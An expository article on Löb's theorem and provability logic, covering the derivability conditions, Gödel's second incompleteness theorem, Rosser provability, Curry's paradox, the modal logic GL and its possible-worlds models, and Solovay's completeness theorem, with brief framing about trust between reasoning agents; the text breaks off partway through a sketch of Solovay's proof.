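# Löb's theorem, provability logic and trust between reasoning agents

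## Formal theories, proofs and statements of consistency

Löb's theorem concerns what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb published it in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Roughly, a theory proves the sentence "if this theory proves φ, then φ" only when it proves φ. The theorem supplies the characteristic axiom of provability logic, a branch of modal logic that treats "is provable" as an operator, as other modal logics treat "is necessary". It has since been used to study how far agents that act on proofs can rely on one another's reasoning. Both uses depend on a few ideas from the 1930s about how a theory of numbers can express facts about proofs.

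### Theories and proofs

A formal theory has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last formula is the theorem.

Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can list every theorem of a theory by working through all possible proofs. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, if a theory is consistent and includes a modest amount of arithmetic, no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is one of its theorems. Someone who has not found a proof of φ may therefore not have searched long enough.

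The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, and its variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A handful of axioms give the basic properties of these symbols, such as that zero is not the successor of any number. The remaining axioms come from the induction scheme. For every formula φ(x), PA has an axiom stating that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. The scheme produces infinitely many axioms, but a computer can easily recognise each one.

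Logicians use PA as the default partly by convention and partly because it has the right strength. Without induction, its axioms are too weak for some of the reasoning about proofs described below. Much stronger theories, such as the set theory ZFC, in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all their work, prove translations of all PA's theorems, so PA's limits apply to them too. From here on, T is any theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can check.

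### Writing "φ is provable" in arithmetic

PA has no symbols for sentences or proofs, only for numbers, so Kurt Gödel gave every expression a code number. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets the number 2. The sentence "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be encoded as a single number by using its entries as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the sentence. Since a proof is a sequence of formulas, the same method gives every proof a code number too. The numbers get enormous, but this doesn't matter as long as there is a mechanical way to convert between expressions and their codes.

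Whether the number n codes a proof in T of the sentence with code m is now a question about two numbers, which a computer can settle by calculation. PA is strong enough to reproduce any such calculation, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) such that, for any particular n and m, T proves Prf(n, m) if n codes a proof of the sentence with code m and refutes it otherwise. Replacing y with the numeral for φ's code and putting "there is a number x such that" in front gives a sentence meaning that some number codes a proof of φ in T. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ, adding a subscript, as in □_PA φ, to name the theory when more than one is under discussion. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that the notation is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

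□φ is different from the claim that T proves φ, which logicians write T ⊢ φ, though the two are easy to confuse. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes them by whether they are stated outside or inside the theory. "T ⊢ φ" is a statement that a person makes from outside T, saying that a finite proof of φ exists in T. □φ is a sentence about numbers in T's own language, so it can appear as a line in T's proofs.

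If φ has a proof, T can verify this by checking the number that encodes it. If φ has no proof, □φ is false, but T may be unable to prove ¬□φ, because this is a claim about infinitely many numbers. T can rule out each number separately and still fail to prove the general statement that no number encodes a proof of φ.

### The derivability conditions

Almost everything that follows depends on three facts about □. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a clumsier set of conditions in 1939, and Löb gave them their present form in his 1955 paper.

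1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. What T proves, T proves to be provable. Example: PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so PA also proves □(2 + 2 = 4).
2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Provability respects modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. Example: PA proves that if "7 is prime" is provable, and "if 7 is prime, then some prime exceeds 5" is provable, then "some prime exceeds 5" is provable.
3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The first condition holds inside T. Example: PA proves □(0 = 1) → □□(0 = 1), even though 0 = 1 presumably has no proof at all.

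The first condition follows from the definition of Prf, because any proof has a code number that T can check. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can carry out this argument about code numbers. The third looks like the first but is much harder to establish, because it is an implication that T must prove for every φ, including those that have no proof. This requires formalising the whole argument for the first condition within T, which takes about a dozen pages according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

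Formulas that do not express provability can also satisfy the conditions. An exercise in the same textbook shows that the formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three. The proofs use only these properties of □, so the theorems apply to any formula that has them.

### Sentences that refer to themselves

The other tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, one can construct a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code. For example, if A(x) is "x is even", there is a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "the code of D is even".

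The construction depends on substitution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* describes as a purely mechanical operation on code numbers as well as on formulas. Let s(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n with the numeral for n. The formula A(s(x)) has some code b. Replacing x with the numeral for b gives the sentence A(s(b)), which we call D. By definition, s(b) is the code of D, because D is the result of putting the numeral for b into the formula with code b. T proves that s(b) has this value, so T also proves that D holds if and only if A holds of D's code.

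The lemma shows only that D and the sentence "D has property A" are provably equivalent in truth value, not that they have the same meaning. People often describe D as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A, which is useful as a figure of speech.

### Consistency and Gödel's second theorem

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Let ⊥ stand for a refutable sentence such as 0 = 1. In classical logic, a theory that proves one contradiction proves every sentence, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥. The consistency statement Con(T) expresses this in arithmetic as ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥ in T.

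Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). The proof uses the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. The next steps can be carried out inside T. If □G holds, the third condition gives □□G, and the first two conditions, applied to the equivalence, give □¬□G. So both □G and its negation are provable, which yields □⊥. T therefore proves □G → □⊥, whose contrapositive is Con(T) → ¬□G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. By the first condition T would then also prove □G, so T would be inconsistent.

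The theorem concerns only proofs in T, so mathematicians may still be able to establish T's consistency by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 with a form of induction that PA cannot justify. A proof of Con(T) in T would have given little reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one expressing its own consistency.

Whether T can prove its own consistency also depends on how one writes the consistency statement. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability that counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, the variant applies to exactly the same sentences as ordinary provability. Yet T can prove that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that the second theorem requires more of a provability formula than picking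 out the right set of sentences. Rosser's formula must violate at least one of the three conditions, because otherwise the argument above would apply to it.

### Consistent but wrong

A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences of arithmetic, where "true" means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, because ⊥ is false. A consistent theory need not be sound. The standard counterexample is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

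Assume that PA is consistent. If PA + ¬Con(PA) proved a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the extended theory is consistent. It also proves ¬Con(PA), which is false, and therefore its own inconsistency, since any proof of ⊥ from PA's axioms is also a proof from the larger set. The logician Robert Solovay gave this example in a mailing list post, *PA is consistent* (Solovay, 2004), and conceded that someone who doubts PA's consistency might find it unconvincing. He suggested that such a reader start instead from Robinson arithmetic, which is PA without induction. A very weak theory, which logicians commonly take as the benchmark of finitary reasoning, is then enough to carry out the whole argument.

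The consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms, although no number does. For each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that this number does not code such a proof. No contradiction follows, because some structures satisfy all of PA's axioms and contain, besides the ordinary numbers, extra elements larger than all of them. In a structure that satisfies ¬Con(PA), the "proof" is one of these extra elements. Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, adds that the list of axioms used in this "proof" must be non-standard too. PA proves the consistency of every finite collection of its own axioms, so an ordinary finite list could not yield 0 = 1. Some items on the list are therefore not axioms of PA, or even formulas, since they would be infinitely long.

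### The reflection principle

Consistency is thus too little to ask of a theory on whose results one means to rely. The natural demand is soundness, and the obvious way to state it would be a single sentence: everything T proves is true. Arithmetic cannot express that sentence. Alfred Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula defines truth for arithmetical sentences; if there were one, the diagonal lemma applied to its negation would produce a version of the liar paradox. Logicians therefore state soundness piecemeal, as the family of all sentences of the form

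□φ → φ,

with one instance for each φ. This family is the reflection principle for T.

The schema □φ → φ is a good formal version of "I trust T" because it captures how someone relies on a theory. Suppose a mathematician hears from a reliable proof checker that T proves φ, but never sees the proof. If she trusts T, she will go on to use φ. The schema's instance for φ justifies that step, and the whole schema justifies it in advance for every φ. Trust between theories can be defined the same way. T trusts U if T proves □_U φ → φ for every φ. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes trust between logical agents in similar terms, as the ability to prove that another agent's conclusions will be true.

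The consistency statement is the instance of the reflection principle in which φ is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥. The full principle is stronger than consistency. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so its consistency statement is true, but its reflection principle fails when φ is ¬Con(PA), because the theory proves this sentence and the sentence is false.

By the second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove all of its own reflection principle, since it cannot prove the instance for ⊥. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* calls this a problem of self-trust. Löb's theorem shows that T also cannot prove the instance for any other φ that it does not already prove.

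### Stronger theories and PA+1

A theory is stronger than T if it proves everything that T proves and something more. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), the simplest way to strengthen PA is to add Con(PA) as an axiom, which gives PA+1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines a tower of theories in this way. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. With □ for provability in PA, the axiom added by PA+1 is ¬□⊥ and the axiom added by PA+2 is ¬□□⊥. The second box appears because PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, the negation of the axiom that PA+1 adds.

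The extra axiom gives PA+1 many new theorems about what PA does not prove. PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, but it cannot prove that it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 can prove this, because if PA proved 2 + 2 = 5, it would prove a contradiction, which the new axiom rules out. The same reasoning works for any sentence that PA refutes.

If PA is sound, Con(PA) is true, so PA+1 is also sound, and the same argument applies at every level of the tower. So does the second incompleteness theorem. PA+1 does not prove Con(PA+1), for example, so PA+2 is stronger still. But a theory stronger than PA need not be sound, even if PA is. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves everything PA proves and also ¬Con(PA), which contradicts PA+1 and is false if PA is sound.

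## Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel's proof uses a sentence G that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability. The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence H with T ⊢ H ↔ □H, which can be read loosely as "I am provable". In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves H.

If T is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. No such argument settles whether H is true. Assume that T is sound. If T proves H, then □H and H are both true. If T does not prove H, both are false. Either possibility looks coherent, much as the English sentence "This sentence is true" could be true or false without contradiction.

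Henkin asked only whether the sentence was provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable). Halbach and Visser (2014) suggest in *The Henkin Sentence* that he had already ruled out a refutation. If T refuted H, it would prove ¬□H, which says that H has no proof. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T could then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem if T is consistent.

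The logician Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that T proves P of a sentence's code exactly when T proves the sentence. This condition admits some odd formulas, including a simple one that Henkin supplied. In it, P(x) means "x is the code of a provable sentence, and x is not q", where q is chosen to be the code of the sentence P(q). P(q) implies that q differs from q, so T refutes P(q). P still holds of exactly the codes of provable sentences, because the only code it excludes, q, belongs to a sentence that T does not prove. Changing "and x is not q" to "or x is q" produces a sentence that T proves.

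In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that a formula of this kind expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even though it is true of the same sentences. The question about the ordinary formula remained open until Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that H is a theorem. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general statement that now bears Löb's name. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

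### The theorem

Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence φ,

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves every implication ending in φ. So T proves the instance of the reflection principle for φ exactly when it proves φ. Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question. T proves H ↔ □H, and therefore □H → H, so T proves H.

The formalised version is a single sentence that T proves for each φ:

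□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ expresses the theorem inside T's own language, and it later became the characteristic axiom of the modal logic GL. Without the outer boxes it would be (□φ → φ) → φ, which can be false. If T is consistent and φ is 0 = 1, then □φ is false, so □φ → φ is true even though φ is false. The theorem therefore requires that T prove □φ → φ, and the truth of □φ → φ is not enough.

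### The proof

The proof uses the three derivability conditions. D1 is the rule that if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, D2 is □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), and D3 is □φ → □□φ. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then φ", gives a sentence ψ that one can read as "if this sentence is provable, then φ". T then proves the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
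2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 again.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
8. □ψ → □φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □ψ → φ, from line 8 and the hypothesis □φ → φ.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

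The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9. The first eight lines hold for every φ and show that if ψ is provable, then so is φ. The hypothesis lets us replace "φ is provable" with φ, which gives line 9. Line 9 is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and the rest follows.

One can prove the formalised version by repeating the whole argument inside T, but Halbach and Visser give a shorter proof that applies the theorem to the formalised version itself. Let λ be this sentence, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By the theorem, it is enough for T to prove □λ → λ. Working in T, we assume □λ and □(□φ → φ). D3 turns the second assumption into □□(□φ → φ). By D2, this and □λ give □□φ. By D2 again, □□φ and □(□φ → φ) give □φ. So T proves □λ → λ, and therefore λ.

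The theorem also follows from its formalised version. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves □(□φ → φ) by D1, □φ by the formalised version, and φ by modus ponens.

A later relative, Payor's lemma, starts from a stronger hypothesis and needs neither ψ nor D3.

### A theory that could vouch for its proof of a conjecture

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. Critch explains the original theorem by applying it to a conjecture. This section uses P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has proved or refuted it, and it can be stated as a sentence φ of arithmetic.

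Suppose the mathematician with the proof checker wants to justify, within T, relying on a future report that T proves φ. She looks for a proof in T of □φ → φ. This seems a modest aim, since the implication doesn't require a proof of φ to exist, and one might hope to derive it from general facts about T's axioms and rules, without complexity theory.

If she succeeds, she can append the twelve lines above to her proof to get a proof of P ≠ NP. The added lines contain no ideas about computation and would work for any sentence. If general facts about T were enough to prove □φ → φ, they would presumably also be enough to prove "if T proves P = NP, then P = NP". T would then prove both P ≠ NP and P = NP, and so would be inconsistent.

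If the conjecture is false, a proof of □φ → φ alone would be just as bad, because T would then prove a false sentence. A sound T can therefore prove the implication only if P ≠ NP is true and provable in T. In that case the implication adds nothing, because T can prove the conjecture directly.

### Soundness is untouched

Löb's theorem limits which sentences of the form □φ → φ T can prove, but leaves open whether they are true, so T can be trustworthy even though it cannot prove all of them. When T is PA, for example, all of these sentences are true if PA is sound. If PA does not prove φ, □φ is false and the implication holds trivially. If PA does prove φ, soundness makes φ true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out, in presenting the theorem, that everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, yet PA can prove the formal version of this fact only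 for sentences it already proves.

Löb's theorem implies that if T does not prove φ, then T is consistent with "φ is provable and false". Since φ has no actual proof, the "proof" in any model of T plus this statement must be non-standard, as in models of PA + ¬Con(PA). The consistency is therefore no sign that T might really prove a falsehood.

The theorem also doesn't stop T from using its own results. Once T has proved φ, φ can appear in any later proof. But T cannot in general go from "φ has a proof" to φ without having the proof itself. If T proved every instance of its own reflection principle, it would prove every sentence, including ⊥, and so could not be trusted.

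### Curry's paradox

Löb ended his paper with a paradox in ordinary language, which the referee had also suggested. Let A be any sentence, and let C be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then A." Suppose that C is true. Then if C is true, A holds, because that is what C states. Together with the supposition, this gives A. So we have shown, without any supposition, that if C is true, then A holds. That is what C states, so C is true, and therefore A holds. Since A can be any sentence, the argument would prove false sentences as well as true ones.

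The logician Haskell Curry had published a related paradox about properties in 1942, and all paradoxes of this kind are named after him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017), Löb and Peter Geach, both writing in 1955, were the first to derive the paradox from principles about truth alone. Löb's paradox came out of the proof of his theorem, whereas Gödel had started with a known paradox about truth and adapted it into a theorem about provability.

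The sentence ψ in Löb's proof is C with "provable" in place of "true". The two arguments differ at the step from "C is true" to what C says, which seems to need no justification. The corresponding step in Löb's proof, from □ψ to ψ, would be an instance of the reflection principle, which T may not be able to prove. The proof instead uses □ψ to derive the provability of other sentences, reaching □φ by line 8. Without the hypothesis □φ → φ, the argument would stop there, having shown only that φ is provable if ψ is.

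Curry's reasoning proves every sentence because it assumes that one can always pass from "A is true" to A, whereas Löb's reasoning proves φ only when T already proves □φ → φ. The usual response to the paradox is to deny that a consistent classical theory has a predicate satisfying "'A' is true if and only if A" for all its sentences, which agrees with Tarski's result on truth. Provability needs no similar restriction, because nobody has to assume that T proves □φ → φ for every φ.

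In an essay for Inference (2021), the philosopher Graham Priest finds this diagnosis too quick. On the usual view, some instances of the principle about truth are false. But the instances of □φ → φ are all true, so one might expect a good axiom system for arithmetic to prove them. Priest points to systems that do. These systems are inconsistent, but in their logic a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Löb's proof fails in them because modus ponens fails.

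However, this gives up too much if the aim is trust. The purpose of proving □φ → φ was to justify inferring φ from □φ, and that inference uses modus ponens.

### The equivalence with Gödel's second theorem

When φ is ⊥, the sentence □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T). Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥.

Conversely, one can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's by applying Gödel's theorem to T + ¬φ, the theory T with the added axiom ¬φ.

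1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves the contrapositive, ¬φ → ¬□φ.
2. So T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, the sentence saying that T does not prove φ.
3. T proves φ exactly when T + ¬φ is inconsistent, because a proof of φ contradicts the new axiom, and a contradiction derived from ¬φ amounts to a proof of φ by reductio. T can itself prove this equivalence.
4. So T + ¬φ proves Con(T + ¬φ), its own consistency statement.
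5. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

The short version in *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* goes straight from the second step to the last. The middle steps are necessary because Gödel's theorem concerns a theory's statement of its *own* consistency, and ¬□φ, as written, is a statement about T.

This derivation also explains why the mathematician could not get her guarantee about P ≠ NP. If T proved the guarantee, then T with P = NP added as an axiom would prove its own consistency.

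It is unclear who first noticed the argument. In *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, the logician Smorynski (2012) recalls that he rediscovered it around 1974 and heard that it was Kreisel's, but that Kreisel denied ever having seen it. The earliest discovery Smorynski knows of is Saul Kripke's, from 1967.

### Rosser's predicate and the conditions behind the proof

The twelve-line proof uses only the diagonal lemma, ordinary logic, and conditions D1, D2 and D3. Rosser's variant of provability is an example of what can happen when these three conditions don't all hold. In Rosser's sense, φ is provable, written □ᴿφ, if it has a proof and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ.

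T can prove ¬□ᴿ⊥ by a finite check. T proves ¬⊥, so some number n codes a proof of ¬⊥. A proof of ⊥ with a code above n would not count towards □ᴿ⊥, because the proof of ¬⊥ has a smaller code. That leaves only the numbers below n, and T can verify one by one that none of them codes a proof of ⊥.

T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, which is equivalent to □ᴿ⊥ → ⊥. T therefore proves an instance of reflection for a sentence that it does not prove, so Löb's theorem is false of □ᴿ. D1 still holds, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the code of an actual proof of φ, and T can prove that none of them codes a proof of ¬φ. So D2 or D3 must fail. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, explains that no Rosser predicate satisfies both, and that which one fails depends on how proofs are coded. Logicians have constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy only D2, only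 D3, or neither.

D2 may fail for □ᴿ. Suppose that φ → χ and φ are both provable in Rosser's sense. Joining their proofs gives an ordinary proof of χ, but this proof usually has a larger code than either of them. To conclude □ᴿχ, T must also prove that no proof of ¬χ has a smaller code. This would follow from T's consistency, which T cannot prove.

Kurahashi also describes a cruder predicate, due to Andrzej Mostowski, that counts a proof only if it is not a proof of ⊥. This makes consistency true by definition. The predicate satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2.

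The odd formula P from the exchange between Kreisel and Henkin also violates D2, and it shows that even the equivalence between Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem depends on the conditions. Gödel's second theorem holds for P because T cannot prove that ⊥ lacks the property P. Löb's theorem fails for the sentence P(q), where q is the code of that same sentence, because T proves "if P(q), then P(q)" but refutes P(q) and so does not prove it.

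D1, D2 and D3 also hold for formulas that do not express provability. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, notes that x = x satisfies all three. Löb's answer to Henkin still worked, because it only required that every reasonable provability formula meet the conditions. According to Visser, Kreisel later came to think that a formula is a sensible provability predicate only if the theory can verify conditions like these. By that standard □ᴿ would not count as provability, but even someone who rejects the standard has good reasons not to base trust on □ᴿ.

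One reason is that even an inconsistent theory can be consistent in Rosser's sense. Let U be an inconsistent theory in which some proof of ¬⊥ has a smaller code than any proof of ⊥. Then U proves every sentence, but ⊥ is not provable in U in Rosser's sense, and PA can prove this by a finite check. A proof of ¬□ᴿ⊥ is therefore no evidence that a theory is consistent in the ordinary sense.

T also cannot transfer the guarantee to ordinary proofs. If it could prove □⊥ → □ᴿ⊥, it could use ¬□ᴿ⊥ to prove ¬□⊥, its ordinary consistency statement. So the guarantee does not cover a normal proof checker, which accepts a correct proof of φ without first searching all smaller numbers for a proof of ¬φ.

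Consistency is the instance of reflection for ⊥, but trust requires every instance. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) cites Richard Montague's result that no consistent theory can prove every instance for any provability predicate, including Rosser's. To see why, let γ be a sentence such that T ⊢ γ ↔ ¬□ᴿγ, and suppose that T proves □ᴿγ → γ. Then T proves □ᴿγ → ¬□ᴿγ, hence ¬□ᴿγ, and hence γ. By D1 it also proves □ᴿγ, so T is inconsistent. The argument doesn't use D2 or D3, so giving up those conditions can let a consistent theory prove a consistency statement, but not the whole reflection principle.

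## The modal logic of provability

Löb's theorem and the derivability conditions hold for every sentence φ, so one can treat □ as an operator on unspecified sentences and ask what general laws it obeys. When □ stands for provability in PA, the laws that PA can prove are exactly the theorems of a modal logic named GL, after Gödel and Löb. A program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL.

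### Axioms and rules

The formulas of GL are built from ⊥, →, □ and variables p, q and so on, which stand for arbitrary sentences. The other connectives are abbreviations. For example, ¬A is A → ⊥, and ⊤ is ¬⊥. The formula ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A, which means that the theory does not refute A, i.e. that A is consistent with the theory.

GL has three kinds of axiom:

- every formula with the form of a propositional tautology,
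- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom,
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

Its two rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which leads from a theorem A to □A.

Necessitation corresponds to the first derivability condition, the distribution axiom to the second, and Löb's axiom to the formalised version of his theorem. The third condition, □p → □□p, is not listed because Dick de Jongh showed that it follows from the rest. The proof applies Löb's axiom to the formula B = p ∧ □p.

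1. □B → □p, because B → p is a tautology, to which we apply necessitation and distribution.
2. p → (□B → B), because p and □B together give □p by line 1, and so give B.
3. □p → □(□B → B), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. □(□B → B) → □B, which is Löb's axiom for B.
5. □B → □□p, because B → □p is a tautology.
6. □p → □□p, from lines 3, 4 and 5.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's axiom first appeared as a modal principle in Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics. The paper did not discuss arithmetic.

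### Why □p → p is not an axiom

Many modal logics include the axiom □p → p. In a logic of knowledge, for instance, it means that whatever one knows is true. Adding it to GL would make every formula a theorem. For any formula p, necessitation would give □(□p → p), Löb's axiom would then give □p, and the new axiom would give p.

In 1933 Gödel suggested treating provability as a modal operator, in a logic now known as S4, which includes □p → p. S4 suits an informal notion of proof, in which anything proved is true, but it cannot describe what a theory proves about its own formal proofs.

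GL also has theorems that look strange under most other readings of □. One is □◇A → □B, for any A and B. If a theory proves that some sentence is consistent with it, the theory proves everything. An inconsistent theory refutes every sentence, so ◇A implies ¬□⊥. A theory that proves ◇A therefore proves its own consistency, and by Löb's axiom for ⊥ it also proves ⊥, from which every sentence follows.

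Reading □ as "provable and true" restores □p → p, since □φ then means "φ, and φ has a proof", which trivially implies φ. Robert Goldblatt and George Boolos showed that the logic of this reading is Grz, a known extension of S4. Löb's argument does not apply, because it needs an arithmetical formula meaning "x is provable and true", and Tarski's theorem rules one out. But the new reading does not help a mathematician infer φ from hearing that a proof of φ exists, because she would already need φ to establish that φ is provable and true.

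### Possible worlds

Like other modal logics, GL has models made of possible worlds. A model consists of a set of worlds, arrows between some of them, and a choice of which variables are true at which world. The connectives work as usual at each world. □A is true at a world w if A is true at every world that an arrow from w leads to. At a world with no outgoing arrows, □A is therefore true for every A, including ⊥.

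Roughly, one can think of the worlds as structures that satisfy PA's axioms. A world where □⊥ is true resembles the structures that satisfy ¬Con(PA), in which a non-standard element satisfies the formula for "is a proof of a contradiction".

In models for GL, the arrows must be transitive, meaning that if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one also leads from u to w. There must also be no infinite chain of arrows w₁ → w₂ → w₃ and so on. This rules out an arrow from a world to itself, since one could follow it forever.

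Here is a model in which □p → p fails. It has three worlds, a, b and c, with arrows from a to b, from b to c and from a to c. The variable p is true at b and c but false at a.

| World | p | □p | □p → p | □(□p → p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | false | true | false | true |
| b | true | true | true | true |
| c | true | true | true | true |

At a, □p is true because p is true at both b and c, but p is false. Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, still holds at all three worlds because □p does. Now suppose p is false everywhere. Then □p is true at c, which has no outgoing arrows, so □p → p fails there. That makes □(□p → p) false at a and b, so the axiom holds at those worlds because its antecedent is false.

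The general argument uses both conditions. Suppose that Löb's axiom fails at some world w, so that □(□p → p) is true there and □p is false. Then an arrow leads from w to some world where p is false. If every such world had an arrow to a world where p is false, we could keep moving from one to the next, and transitivity would keep each of them within reach of w. This would give an infinite chain, which the other condition rules out. So an arrow leads from w to some world v where p is false and from which no arrow leads to a world where p is false. Then □p is true at v and p is false, so □p → p is false at v. Since an arrow leads from w to v, □(□p → p) is false at w, which contradicts the assumption.

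Without the second condition, Löb's axiom can fail, even in a model with a single world that has an arrow to itself. If p is false at that world, then □p is false too, so □p → p and □(□p → p) are both true. The axiom □(□p → p) → □p is therefore false there.

### Completeness and decidability

Every theorem of GL is true at every world of every such model. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved the converse, without knowing that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, and de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the result independently. Segerberg also showed that if GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of some finite model whose worlds form a tree.

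This makes GL decidable. A program can check whether A is a theorem by searching for a countermodel among trees up to a depth computed from A. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for several standard modal logics, including S4. This means that a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of A, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory reduces to it. A polynomial-time method for GL would therefore imply P = NP.

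The match between proofs and models holds for single formulas but not for infinite sets of them. One counterexample is the infinite list ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂) and so on. Every finite part of this list has a model, and any derivation uses only finitely many formulas, so no contradiction follows from the list in GL. Yet the whole list has no model, because it would require an infinite chain of worlds.

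### Solovay's theorem

To compare GL with PA, we need a way of turning modal formulas into arithmetical sentences. A translation f assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each variable, leaves the connectives as they are, and turns □A into the sentence saying that PA proves f(A). Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that

GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ f(A) for every translation f.

The direction from left to right was already clear, because PA proves every translation of GL's axioms and both rules preserve provability in PA. The other direction means that if a formula is not a theorem of GL, some choice of sentences for its variables produces a sentence that PA does not prove.

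For example, Solovay's theorem and a model with three worlds are enough to show that PA is incomplete. The formula □p ∨ □¬p fails at the root of a model with two further worlds, one where p is true and one where it is false. By Solovay's theorem, there is then a sentence φ for which PA does not prove □φ ∨ □¬φ. PA can neither prove nor refute φ, since by the first derivability condition a proof of either φ or ¬φ would give a proof of the disjunction.

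De Jongh and others showed in 1991 that the theorem holds for PA and any other theory that includes a weak form of induction, proves that powers of 2 exist, and proves no false sentence saying that some number has a property a computer can check. If they are sound, PA, PA+1 and ZFC therefore all have the same provability logic, GL, even though they differ in strength, when □ refers in each case to the theory's own proofs.

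PA + ¬Con(PA) fails the second condition. It proves its own inconsistency, so its provability logic contains □⊥, which is not a theorem of GL. That logic is GL with □⊥ as an additional axiom, and it proves □A for every A.

### How the proof works

Suppose GL does not prove A. Then A is false at the root of some finite tree. Solovay showed how to build a copy of this tree out of sentences of arithmetic.

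Number the worlds 1 to n, starting with the root, and add a world 0 with arrows to all the others. Define a function h that starts at world 0 and goes through the natural numbers in order. From world i, h moves to world j if an arrow leads from i to j and the current number codes a proof in PA that h does not stay at j forever. Otherwise it remains at i. The definition of h refers to proofs about h itself, which the diagonal lemma allows.

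Let Sᵢ be the sentence "h comes to rest at world i". PA can prove the following facts.

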